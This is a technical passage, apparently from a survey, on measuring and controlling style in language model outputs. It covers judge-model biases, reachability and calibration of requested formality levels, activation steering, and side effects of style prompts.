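More detailed instructions can change the kind of errors a judge makes without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models decide whether answers to difficult exam questions were correct, and showed them the right answer to each question. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and the amount of detail in the prompt barely affected their accuracy. Wrong answers that the judges accepted made up 81% of their errors with short prompts and 52% with long ones.

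A judge that errs more often towards "yes" inflates any count of "yes" verdicts. In 1,000 verdicts with 35 errors, a judge with the short prompt would give about 28 wrong "yes" verdicts and 7 wrong "no" verdicts, so the share of "yes" verdicts would be about two percentage points too high. With the long prompt, the errors would almost cancel out. Style is more open to interpretation than an exam answer with a known solution, so a style judge may make more errors and the difference could be larger.

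The choice of scale can also affect ratings. The same ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted to a range of 1 to 7 and compared with human ratings. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems, probably because judges treated 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3 for toxicity, but a judge that considers it neutral and gives it 0 puts it halfway up the scale. A zero in the middle makes more sense for formality, which has two opposite ends.

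Sentiment ratings were much steadier. The judges' averages differed from people's by only 0.07 points, and more detailed prompts made almost no difference. But the ranking of the judges changed with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the best three on sentiment with seven-point scales and among the worst three with a scale from 0 to 100. A test that uses only one prompt and scale may therefore pick the wrong judge.

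Small changes to the wording of a judge's prompt can affect individual scores. Kialy and colleagues tried two other versions of their formality prompt, which asked for the "level of formality" and the register. The original scores had a correlation of 0.77 with each new set, and 89% of the texts varied by less than 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the judge is fairly insensitive to wording. That is reasonable for averages, but the judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.77 with the English speaker's, so rewording the prompt could change the order of the texts about as much as having a person score them instead.

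Older judges were more sensitive to how a question was worded. In *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) tried 11 wordings of each question about sentiment rewrites. When they called the two sentences "A" and "B" instead of "S1" and "S2", they could not extract a score from most of the answers given by one model, Falcon. Averaging the scores from all 11 wordings made the results more robust, and for two of the three main judges the average matched people's style ratings better than any single wording did. But they left unusable answers out of the results, so a judge's correlation with people's ratings doesn't show how often it failed to give a usable answer.

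### Length and order

Judges tend to prefer longer replies, and a style prompt often changes the length. *JudgeProfile* (2026) relates judges' preferences to attributes of the replies. Choosing the more verbose of two replies predicted the judge's preference 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 64.7% for elaboration, 64.3% for friendliness and 63.0% for enthusiasm. These figures measure preference rather than judgements of style, and a longer reply is sometimes better. But they suggest that a judge may favour a warm reply for reasons other than its warmth, just as ChatGPT gave negative replies lower marks for appropriateness.

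Suppose the formal reply about the strike had also included the sentence "Such disruptions can cause considerable inconvenience". A judge might then choose that reply because the new sentence is formal or because the reply is longer. To find out which, the developer can add a casual sentence of the same length to the neutral reply and ask the judge again. A simpler precaution is to request the same length in both prompts, as *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* does. Neither method works for a style such as "concise", where length is part of the request.

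Order matters only when the judge sees more than one text. Suppose a judge picks whichever reply comes first in a share b of comparisons, and in the rest it chooses the styled reply with probability w. The expected win rate is then

- (1 − b) × w + b, if the styled reply always comes first
- (1 − b) × w, if it always comes second
- (1 − b) × w + b/2, if the order is random

With b = 0.2 and w = 0.9, the win rate is 92% when the reply written with the style prompt is shown first, 72% when it is shown second, and 82% in random order. Random order removes the advantage of being shown first but pulls the win rate towards 50%, so a strong style prompt looks weaker than it is. Showing every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgements but lets us measure b, which is the gap between 92% and 72%. Dividing 72% by 1 − b, or 0.8, then gives w, 90%.

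Lukassen and colleagues found that order is a smaller problem with recent judges, but it is still easy to check. Telling the judge to ignore order doesn't show whether order affected its ratings. Xu and Sheng include this instruction in their quality prompt, though it is of little use there because the reference answer always comes before the reply. Ratings can also depend on order if the judge receives many texts at once. Kialy and colleagues sent texts to the judge in batches of 20, so a plain sentence might have received a different score among slangy sentences than among formal ones.

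### Using a second judge

A second judge can reveal errors specific to the first. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each model tended to rate either too high or too low, for both sentiment and toxicity. Asking the same model again would not remove this tendency. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from people's ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

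The second judge should preferably come from a different company, because a judge may favour text from its own model or a related one. In the exam test, Gemini 3.7 Flash marked answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favoured a related model. They did not have it mark another company's answers, so it may just be lenient towards any model's answers.

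Xu and Sheng relied on OpenAI's models at almost every stage. GPT-4 wrote the training samples for preference fine-tuning and the reference answers for the quality score, and a GPT-4-based evaluator chose the direction for each weight edit. GPT-4o then scored the results. The edits may therefore favor replies that GPT-4 and related models in particular rate highly. Xu and Sheng could easily have tested this by using a judge model from another company.

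Two judges can agree and both be wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of replies and are wrong about 1.2% of those. If they instead make half of their errors on the same replies, they agree on 90% of replies and are wrong about 5.6% of those. The second pair would seem more reliable because they agree more often, but a larger share of the verdicts they agree on would be wrong.

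Different judges may make the same mistakes. On toxicity, the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test agreed with one another slightly better than with people (0.96 compared with 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer with two judges should therefore have people read the replies on which the judges disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

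## Asking for a degree of a style

A bank that asks for formal replies may want them only slightly formal. If a customer mentions a taxi strike, for example, "I regret to learn of this development" may be too formal. A slight degree of formality is harder to get, because a reply can fail by having too much of the style as well as too little.

Style accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose a developer asks two models for four levels of formality, and a scorer rates the replies from 0 to 100 (with invented numbers):

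| Requested level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 95 |
| 70 | 69 | 95 |
| 80 | 81 | 95 |
| 90 | 88 | 95 |

If any score above 50 counts as formal, both models have a style accuracy of 100%. But Model A's scores differ from the requested level by 1.5 points on average, and Model B's differ by 20, because its replies to these requests are all very formal, whatever level the prompt specifies. The prompt effect also fails to measure how closely a model matches the requested level. If Model B answers every request below 50 with a score of 5, its prompt effect is a perfect 100 points, even though it produces only two levels of formality.

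### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as robots, has more precise terms for this problem. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies them to conversations with a model. It treats a conversation as a process that starts from an opening text, x₀. At each turn, the user supplies a prompt, u, and the model produces a new text, x. A scorer, h, then measures some property of that text, such as its formality, and gives a score, y = h(x).

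- A level of formality is reachable from an opening if some sequence of prompts leads the model to it. After t turns, the reachable levels are all the values of y that some choice of u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ can produce.
- A range of levels is controllable if the model can reach every level in it from every opening.
- A model is calibrated if the level it produces matches the level requested.

A model can be controllable without being calibrated. Cheng and colleagues also tested image generators, and two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, could produce every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. SmolLM3-3B, a small chat model, showed the reverse. It usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but it failed from too many openings to count as controllable.

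The difference matters because poor calibration is often fixable. If a request for 25% formality reliably produces 40%, a developer who wants 40% can ask for 25%. This adjustment can't help if the model never produces 40%.

### How many conversations a test needs

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable levels from a sample of conversations. They first allow a margin of error, because there may be no text that scores exactly 0.333. For formality scores from 0 to 1, they use a margin of 0.1 and divide the scale into ten bins. The number of conversations needed from one opening is then

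m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

- m is the number of conversations.
- N is the number of bins.
- p is the smallest share of conversations that makes a bin count as reachable.
- δ is the acceptable risk of missing at least one bin that counts.

If a bin receives at least a share p of conversations, one conversation misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and all m miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term in the formula's brackets. The first term is needed because each conversation can fill only one bin, so ten bins need at least ten conversations.

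With N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the calculation is

log(0.05/10) / log(1 − 0.05) = −5.298 / −0.0513 = 103.3

so the test needs 104 conversations. Doubling the number of bins raises this only to 117, but lowering p to 0.01 raises it to 528. Rarely reached levels are therefore the expensive ones to find.

Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, another small chat model. They used 10,000 replies to determine which levels the model could reach, then ran the 104-sample test 200 times. The test found all those levels in at least 95% of the runs, as the formula guarantees. About 40 samples would have been enough for this model, but the formula requires more because it has to work for any model.

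An empty bin shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one conversation in twenty ends there, which is a weaker claim than "unreachable" suggests. If 1% of conversations end in a bin, a sample of 104 will contain none of them about 35% of the time. The result also applies only to the prompts in the sample. A model that never reaches 20% when the developer asks for a percentage might reach it when asked for a text message to a friend.

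Cheng and colleagues estimate what is controllable by repeating the test from many openings and keeping the levels that appear every time. They want to find the levels that the model can reach from at least 90% of openings. The risk of missing a level grows with the number of openings, so each opening needs a stricter test. With the settings in their experiment, their formulas require at least 57 openings and at least 182 conversations from each, or more than 10,000 conversations per model.

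### Asking for a percentage of formality

Cheng and colleagues tested whether SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could write at a requested level of formality. Another model wrote the openings, which were unrelated to formality. The researchers then asked for a story with a percentage of formality chosen at random from 0 to 100.

A neural scorer that Babakov and colleagues published in 2023 rated each story. If the score was off, the model received an automatic message with the requested and actual percentages, a note that its answer was too formal or too informal, and a request to try again. Each conversation had up to five turns. In the main experiment, the models always chose the most likely token, so their answers involved no randomness.

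Cheng and colleagues used two versions of the first prompt, one with no examples and one with five examples that ranged from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100%.

Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, although the range of controllable levels grew as the conversation went on. All three leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B wasn't. Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated, with a typical error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. Gemma3-4B covered the same range but matched the requests less closely.

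Whether examples or feedback helped more depended on the model. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached more levels with five examples and one attempt than with no examples and five attempts. The reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B. With tokens sampled partly at random, as is normal for chat models, the scores varied more but the overall pattern was the same.

Feedback also often made the models overshoot the target, even though each correction contained both numbers. The overshoot was most visible for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with five examples. A developer who automates this kind of feedback should therefore keep the closest attempt, which may not be the last one.

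### What the scores mean for a reader

Cheng and colleagues print three conversations with Qwen3-4B in full, and these give reason to doubt that it would do as well in ordinary conversation. The prompt gave "Wow I'm so tired" as its example of 25% formality. Asked for 25.65%, the model wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After the correction, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the model picks the example closest to the requested level and changes a few words at a time. This works when a story can be about anything, but a reply has to respond to what the user wrote.

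In another conversation, the request was for 76.19% formality. In the model's first attempt, a woman "checked her ticket, and boarded the train", which scored 64.04%. In the second, she "presented her ticket, and took a seat on the train", which scored 76.31%. Few readers would notice that the second sentence is 12 points more formal. The model could hit a number on this scorer's scale, but people might perceive far fewer levels.

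The third request was for 96.31%. The model began with "Kindly undertake the task of composing a narrative", which is a request for a story rather than a story. Its other four attempts were variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", and none scored below 99.6%. The model kept receiving automatic messages that they were too formal. Yet all five attempts were within the margin of 0.1 that the analysis allows, so a model can count as having reached a level while still being told it missed.

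### Whether larger models do better

Cheng and colleagues also gave the prompt without examples to Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (These conversations had five turns according to the paper's text, but one according to the caption under the results.) Larger models could reach more levels. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and levelled off between 4 and 8 billion.

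Even the largest Qwen model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues compare this with an error of 0.33 for a model that writes at random levels. But a model that always writes at 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25, as would one that writes at 0 for every request below 0.5 and at 1 for every request above it. The average error alone therefore doesn't show that the Qwen model adjusted its style to the exact number requested.

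The correlation between requested and actual levels would reveal the model that always writes at 0.5, since its output never varies. But the model with two settings would still have a correlation of 0.87. The surest way to detect it is to plot the actual levels against the requested ones and look for a step.

Good control of one feature doesn't guarantee good control of another. Cheng and colleagues also asked for sentences with a certain average word length, which a program can measure exactly. With five examples, Qwen3-4B could be controlled over only 7% of the requested range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B. All of these models are small, and the much larger ones that companies now offer may be better at both tasks. A developer can check this by testing several levels, not just the two extremes.

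### Setting the strength outside the prompt

Part of the difficulty is that "76% formal" has no agreed meaning. Subtle differences in style are also hard to describe in a prompt, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (2025). Several research groups have therefore tried to control the strength of a style with a number that acts directly on the model.

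*DIAL* (2026) builds on a method that compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without an instruction and combines them:

p_α ∝ (p without the instruction)^(1 − α) × (p with the instruction)^α

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Setting α to 0 ignores the instruction, 1 gives the ordinary prompted model, and anything above 1 exaggerates the instruction's effect. In the invented example about the taxi strike, "Reply formally" raised the chance of opening with "That is" from 60% to 95%. The chance would be 84% with α = 0.5 and 99.6% with α = 2.

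Calculating both sets of probabilities requires running the model twice for every token. *DIAL* avoids this by training a small add-on that edits the model's activations at one layer to produce roughly the same effect in a single run.

They tested the add-on with Gemma-2-9B on 100 concepts that it had not seen in training. A concept is something for the reply to express, such as Shakespeare, so many of these are not styles. For comparison, they also stated the level in the prompt, either as a number or in words from "very slightly" to "extremely". These are one judge's average scores for how strongly the replies expressed the concept, from 0 to 2:

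| How the researchers set the level | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, number out of 2 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| Prompt, number out of 10 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Prompt, in words | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| Add-on, α from 0.5 to 2 | 0.22 | 1.41 |

Stating the level in the prompt made little difference. The model expressed the concept almost as strongly when told to follow the instruction "very slightly" as when told "extremely". A second judge gave higher scores, but they followed the same pattern.

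The results were similar for seven character traits, including humorous, impolite and optimistic, which are closer to styles. On every model tested, stating the level in the prompt changed the trait score by at most 6.6 points out of 100, while the add-on changed it by 34 to 66.

This comparison may underestimate what prompts can do. It set the level by adding one sentence to a prompt that already asked for the concept or trait, so the model received conflicting requests, one for the full effect and one for a little of it. A separate prompt written for each level might work better, especially with examples, which helped two of the three models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

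The add-on also makes replies less fluent and coherent. As α rose from 0.5 to 2 in the concept test, the average fluency score fell from 1.63 to 1.26 out of 2. On one model, Ministral-8B, replies with the add-on at its highest setting expressed the traits about as strongly as replies with an ordinary prompt (86.7 compared with 86.9), but their coherence was only 44.7 out of 100, compared with 78.2 for the prompt.

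### Whether people notice the difference

Language models did the scoring in those tests. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected over 7,000 judgments from 190 people. They first recorded a model's activations as it processed Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activations for the other categories from the average for that emotion, which gave a style vector v. They then added this vector to the activations a at every layer while the model wrote:

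â = a + λv

Here λ is the strength, and â is the result. The calculation resembles the one Xu and Sheng used for their weight edit, but it starts from texts that people wrote in a certain tone and needs no style prompt.

The model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, responded to 19 requests, such as one to comment on a customer's review of a business. It did so for six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. People rated the intensity of each emotion in the texts from 0 to 7:

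| Emotion | λ = 0 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People clearly noticed the change for every emotion except surprise. More strength didn't always mean more emotion, since joy peaked at 4.63 with λ = 0.30 and then fell. The texts also became harder to understand at high strengths, and Diallo and colleagues recommend a moderate strength of about 0.15.

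An emotion classifier's scores for anger were misleading. People's anger ratings more than tripled, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 out of 1, while its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to more than 0.5. A developer who relied on this classifier would conclude that the method had mostly failed to make the texts angrier.

Diallo and colleagues say that prompts lack this kind of graded control, but their human evaluation didn't test prompts. It varied only the emotion and the strength, so we don't know whether people would notice as much difference between replies to "be slightly angry" and "be very angry". Style vectors and *DIAL*'s add-on also require access to the model's activations, but a developer who uses a model through a company's programming interface usually has only the prompt.

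With any of these methods, the average score can match the requested level even if no single reply does. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained on a random mix of positive and negative replies, in proportions set by the desired level. Its average sentiment followed that level more closely than the averages of three methods that blend two models, although its narrower range of levels may have helped. Such a model could reach the right average by writing some clearly positive replies and some clearly negative ones, so the spread of the scores matters as much as their average.

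## What else changes when a style is requested

A prompt can produce the right amount of the requested style and still have side effects, which are changes in other qualities of the reply. For example, a bank that asks for friendly replies might get them but find that they sound too informal for a bank. Style accuracy covers only the requested style, so detecting side effects requires scoring other qualities as well.

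### Thirteen adjectives

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* measures what else changes when a prompt requests a style with one of 13 adjectives. The adjectives came from 125 papers published between January 2023 and June 2025, which had no standard vocabulary for style. Of the 461 different terms in those papers, 349 appeared in only one paper, and just 16 appeared in five or more. The researchers dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from those 16 to hold length constant, which left efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic, professional, informative and caring.

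Eight models answered 100 everyday messages and 100 task requests, such as questions about software. Each model wrote five styled replies for every message and adjective, plus one neutral reply of about the same length. A single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each styled reply with the neutral one on all 13 qualities and had to pick a winner every time. Replies written to be friendly therefore have a win rate for friendliness and for each of the other 12 qualities, such as professionalism and curiosity. Excluding win rates for the requested style, each model has 156 for each type of message.

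With Llama-3.1-8B, the judge found the friendly reply more professional than the neutral one in 37.6% of 500 comparisons, well below the 50% that would mean no effect. In a later test with new messages, the figure was lower still for all six other models, ranging from 36% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite down to 9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Across all pairs of different styles, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 points. With 500 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce an average difference of only about 2 points, or about 4 if the judge always gave the same verdict on all five replies to a message. The average ranged from 7.8 to 22.3 points depending on the model and message type.

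Many of these changes are improvements. Asking for an expert, professional, informative or helpful reply tended to raise the other three qualities too. The same was true of friendly, polite, engaging and empathetic. Conflicts arose mainly between a quality in one group and a quality in the other.

A second judge, GPT-5.5, also judged the replies of five of the models and agreed with the first judge on 76% of more than 840,000 verdicts. That is mediocre for individual comparisons, but the two judges' win rates differed by only 3.4 points on average, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on one judge. No people rated the replies, so the pattern could still depend on a standard of professionalism that both judges share.

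### Which side effects count as surprising

The researchers wanted to cure the most surprising side effects, so they needed a way to rank them. They used a model that represents words as lists of numbers to measure how similar each pair of adjectives is. Their prediction was that asking for one quality should raise similar qualities and lower dissimilar ones. Let N be the shift in the win rate from 50%, and let Z be how much more similar the two words are than an average pair, with both rescaled to comparable units. If N and Z have opposite signs and the shift is statistically significant, then

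score = |N − Z| × min(|N|, |Z|)

All other pairs score zero. For "friendly" and "professional" with Llama-3.1-8B, N is −0.789 and Z is 1.467. The difference is 2.256, and multiplying it by 0.789 gives a score of 1.78.

This definition of a surprise doesn't match what most readers would find surprising. "Friendly" and "professional" may be scored as similar because people use both to praise staff, but few readers would expect a friendlier reply to sound more professional. On average, the similarity of the words explained only 12.9% of the variation in win rates, so it predicts them poorly.

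The highest score among so many pairs can also be a fluke. For GPT-5-mini on task requests, the highest-scoring side effect was that "professional" made replies more empathetic. On new messages, the professional replies won only 46% of the comparisons for empathy.

### Effects in one direction only

When requesting one style strengthens another, requesting the second may not strengthen the first. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful. On task requests, asking for "expert" replies made them seem more curious, but asking for "curious" replies made them seem less expert.

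The researchers suggest that one adjective can bring in the typical features of another without the reverse happening. A helpful reply might offer further assistance and ask a follow-up question, which both seem outgoing, but an outgoing reply might be sociable without giving much help. An expert may question assumptions and explore alternatives, which looks like curiosity, but a reply made up of questions doesn't show much expertise. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. Whatever the cause, a developer who knows how "expert" affects curiosity still has to test how "curious" affects expertise.

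### The words and content behind the effect

The researchers compared friendly and neutral replies by Gemma-4-E4B in 500 pairs. The judge had found the neutral reply more professional in 87% of them. The friendly replies added adjectives such as "wonderful", "great" and "lovely", along with reassurance, good wishes, offers of help and follow-up questions. In 62% of the pairs, only the friendly reply had an exclamation mark.

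The side effect, that friendly replies seemed less professional, was associated with exclamation marks. Only the friendly reply had an exclamation mark in 66.9% of the pairs in which the neutral reply seemed more professional, compared with 29.2% of the other pairs. The neutral reply seemed more professional in about 94% of the pairs in which only the friendly reply had an exclamation mark, but also in about 76% of the remaining pairs. Banning exclamation marks would therefore probably leave most of the side effect in place.

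In one of the printed examples, from Qwen3.5-9B, the argument changes along with the style. A student writes that the teacher should allow more time for an assignment. The neutral reply says that the deadline "is too tight for such a complex project" and mentions research and high standards. The friendly reply begins "I totally agree!" and says that everyone is rushing and feeling stressed. Both replies take the student's side, but the neutral one argues from the quality of the work and the friendly one mainly from feelings.

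Asking Gemma-4-E4B to be "expert" made its replies seem less efficient. The expert replies added mechanisms, alternatives, special cases and caveats, which might each be useful but together can bury the answer. The effect was weakest when the task left little room for additions. The judge rated the neutral reply more efficient in 52% of comparisons for text-processing tasks and 56% for questions about a passage, compared with 62% to 80% for the other topics.

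These are associations. Replies with exclamation marks probably also have more warm adjectives, so the counts can't show which of the two the judge penalized. Editing one feature at a time and rerunning the judge would separate their effects.

### Four attempted cures

For each model and type of message, the researchers took the side effect with the highest score and tried to remove it without losing the requested style. They tried four methods:

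- A longer prompt names both qualities, as in "Please be friendly but professional". If the side effect is an increase, the prompt says "but not" instead.
- Steering adds a direction for the affected quality to the model's activations, much as Diallo and colleagues did for emotions.
- Preference fine-tuning trains the model to prefer its replies to the longer prompt over its replies to the original one.
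- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its replies to the longer prompt.

After either kind of training, the model received only the original prompt, such as "Please be friendly". The table gives the average change in win rates, in percentage points, with a plus sign in the second column for a change in the desired direction:

| Cure | Affected quality | Requested style | Cases where the requested style still beat neutral |
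|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt, all models | +28.5 | −13.5 | 14 of 16 |
| Longer prompt, open models only | +32.2 | −17.4 | 10 of 12 |
| Steering | +19.2 | −21.9 | 7 of 12 |
| Preference fine-tuning | +29.8 | −26.9 | 5 of 12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +26.6 | −22.1 | 10 of 12 |

The researchers could steer and train only the six open models, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the last three. The second row averages the published win rates for the same 12 cases. On those cases, the longer prompt has the largest gain and the smallest loss, even though it requires no training.

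Preference fine-tuning sometimes replaced one style with another. With the prompt "Please be friendly" still in place, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's win rate for professionalism from 15% to 89% but lowered its win rate for friendliness from 94% to 43%, making the model less friendly than it was with no style prompt. On Gemma-4-31B, the same method barely changed the win rate for professionalism, which went from 16% to 17%.

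The requested style is often lost, but not always. Adding "but professional" to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's prompt raised professionalism from 36% to 81% and friendliness from 70% to 83%. Asking Gemma-4-E4B for expert and efficient replies barely changed expertise, although efficiency rose only from 45% to 50%.

### Errors along and across the request

A neutral reply is only a rough baseline, because the model could have answered in many other ways. In a rewriting task, the original text is a fixed baseline, so researchers can measure exactly what changed and by how much. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat each text as a point whose coordinates are its scores, from 0 to 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

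Fixed formulas do the scoring. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. The two formulas measure different things, so a writer can in principle change one score without changing the other.

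Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7 without changing its formality. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 for both.

The total error is the distance from the output to the goal:

√((0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.4 − 0.6)²) = √0.05 = 0.22

Chang and colleagues split this error into miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration is the error in the change the user requested, divided by the size of that request. The user wanted difficulty to rise by 0.3 and it rose by 0.2, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. Orthogonality is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved. Formality rose by 0.2, so orthogonality is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.2 / 0.28 = 0.71.

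The rewrite fell a third short of the requested change, and its direction was off by 45 degrees. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so 45 degrees gives a score of 0.71. A score of 0 means the text moved along the line of the request, and a score of 1 means it moved at a right angle to it.

Orthogonality measures the direction of a change, not its size. A rewrite that adds 0.01 to formality and changes nothing else would score 1 on a request about difficulty, although nobody would notice the difference. But a model that copies the original word for word has no side effects.

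### Harder to read, and more formal too

Chang and colleagues used 64 texts from news articles, social media, novels and summaries of television episodes, with 32 goals for each text. Each goal was to change three of the four qualities. The median orthogonality for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.718, so in at least half of its rewrites, the direction of the change was 46 degrees or more away from the one requested. Larger Llama models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were nearly as large as those of smaller models.

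When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, texts that became harder to read also tended to become more formal. The two usually go together in writing, as in a contract, which is both harder to read and more formal than a text message. Llama-3.3-70B did worse when a request went against this pattern. Its median error was 0.404 when it had to raise or lower both qualities together, and 0.535 when it had to raise one and lower the other. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models tested also did worse on requests that went against the pattern.

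Better prompts mostly helped models make the requested changes by the right amount. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific editing advice and removing an order to change nothing else cut the median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The order may have made the model too cautious about changes the user wanted. Orthogonality fell slightly with some prompts but stayed high with all of them.

Repeated sampling worked better. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write several versions and kept the one closest to the goal. With four versions, its median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 reached with one attempt. But each doubling of the number of versions, up to 128, reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a score for choosing the best version. That score is easy to compute when a formula defines the goal, but harder when the goal is to sound friendly.

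Finally, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for rewrites close to the goal. They simplified the task to two qualities, difficulty and formality, and requested a change in only one at a time. These are the averages on texts that the model had not seen in training:

| Method | Total error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
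| Best of 128 versions | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training to reduce total error cut that error by more than half, entirely by making the requested change more accurate. Side effects grew slightly. But the original model's orthogonality was low partly because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which it stopped doing after training. Before training, its miscalibration was 0.986, close to the 1.0 that a model would get by copying every text.

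When training penalized only side effects (last row), they nearly disappeared, but the requested changes became less accurate than if the model had done nothing.

Chang and colleagues also report that training closed the gap between requests to change two qualities in the same direction and requests to change them in opposite directions. Average orthogonality, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for same-direction requests and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for opposite-direction requests. The gap closed mainly because the easier, same-direction requests got worse, so this result is weak evidence that the model learned to control the two qualities separately.

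Some individual rewrites do satisfy opposed requests, at least by the formulas used to score them. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the untrained model raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables and kept the sentences about the same length. By the reading-grade formula, that adds roughly seven school grades. The trained model also used longer words, averaging 1.4 syllables, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which roughly offset the longer words and made the text slightly easier to read.

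Another example shows the limits of readability formulas. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model added so many words like "totally" that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, which counts as a side effect, although a teenager might not find the new version harder to read.

### Asking for two qualities at once

If a side effect appears because the prompt left a quality unspecified, the obvious remedy is to specify that quality too. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the prompt sets a separate level for each quality. They used three pairs of qualities they expected to be independent: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. Three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters wrote arguments, continued stories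 and turned data into sentences, with each quality set at a level from 0 ("no presence") to 4 ("maximal presence").

GPT-4.1 compared the five versions of each text in pairs, which gave a ranking from least to most of a quality. Labroo and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the requested order. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.9. They did this first with one quality in the prompt, and then with a second quality added at a fixed level. These are averages of their results over the three tasks:

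| Quality | Llama 3.2-11B, alone | With second quality | Gemma 3-12B, alone | With second quality | Qwen3-14B, alone | With second quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Politeness | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Formality | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
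| Assertiveness | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Every average falls when the second quality is added, but by how much depends heavily on the model. Llama lost half of its control over humour, while Qwen lost almost none. Some individual results hardly changed. In arguments, Llama's correlation for politeness was 0.76 with or without a request for clarity, and Gemma's for formality fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. The paper's title is therefore a little too pessimistic, at least for Qwen.

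Clarity was the hardest quality to control, even when it was the only one requested. Level 0 means a text with no clarity, and a model trained to be helpful may be less likely to write one. Clarity and politeness may also be less independent than they look, since polite people often avoid saying exactly what they mean.

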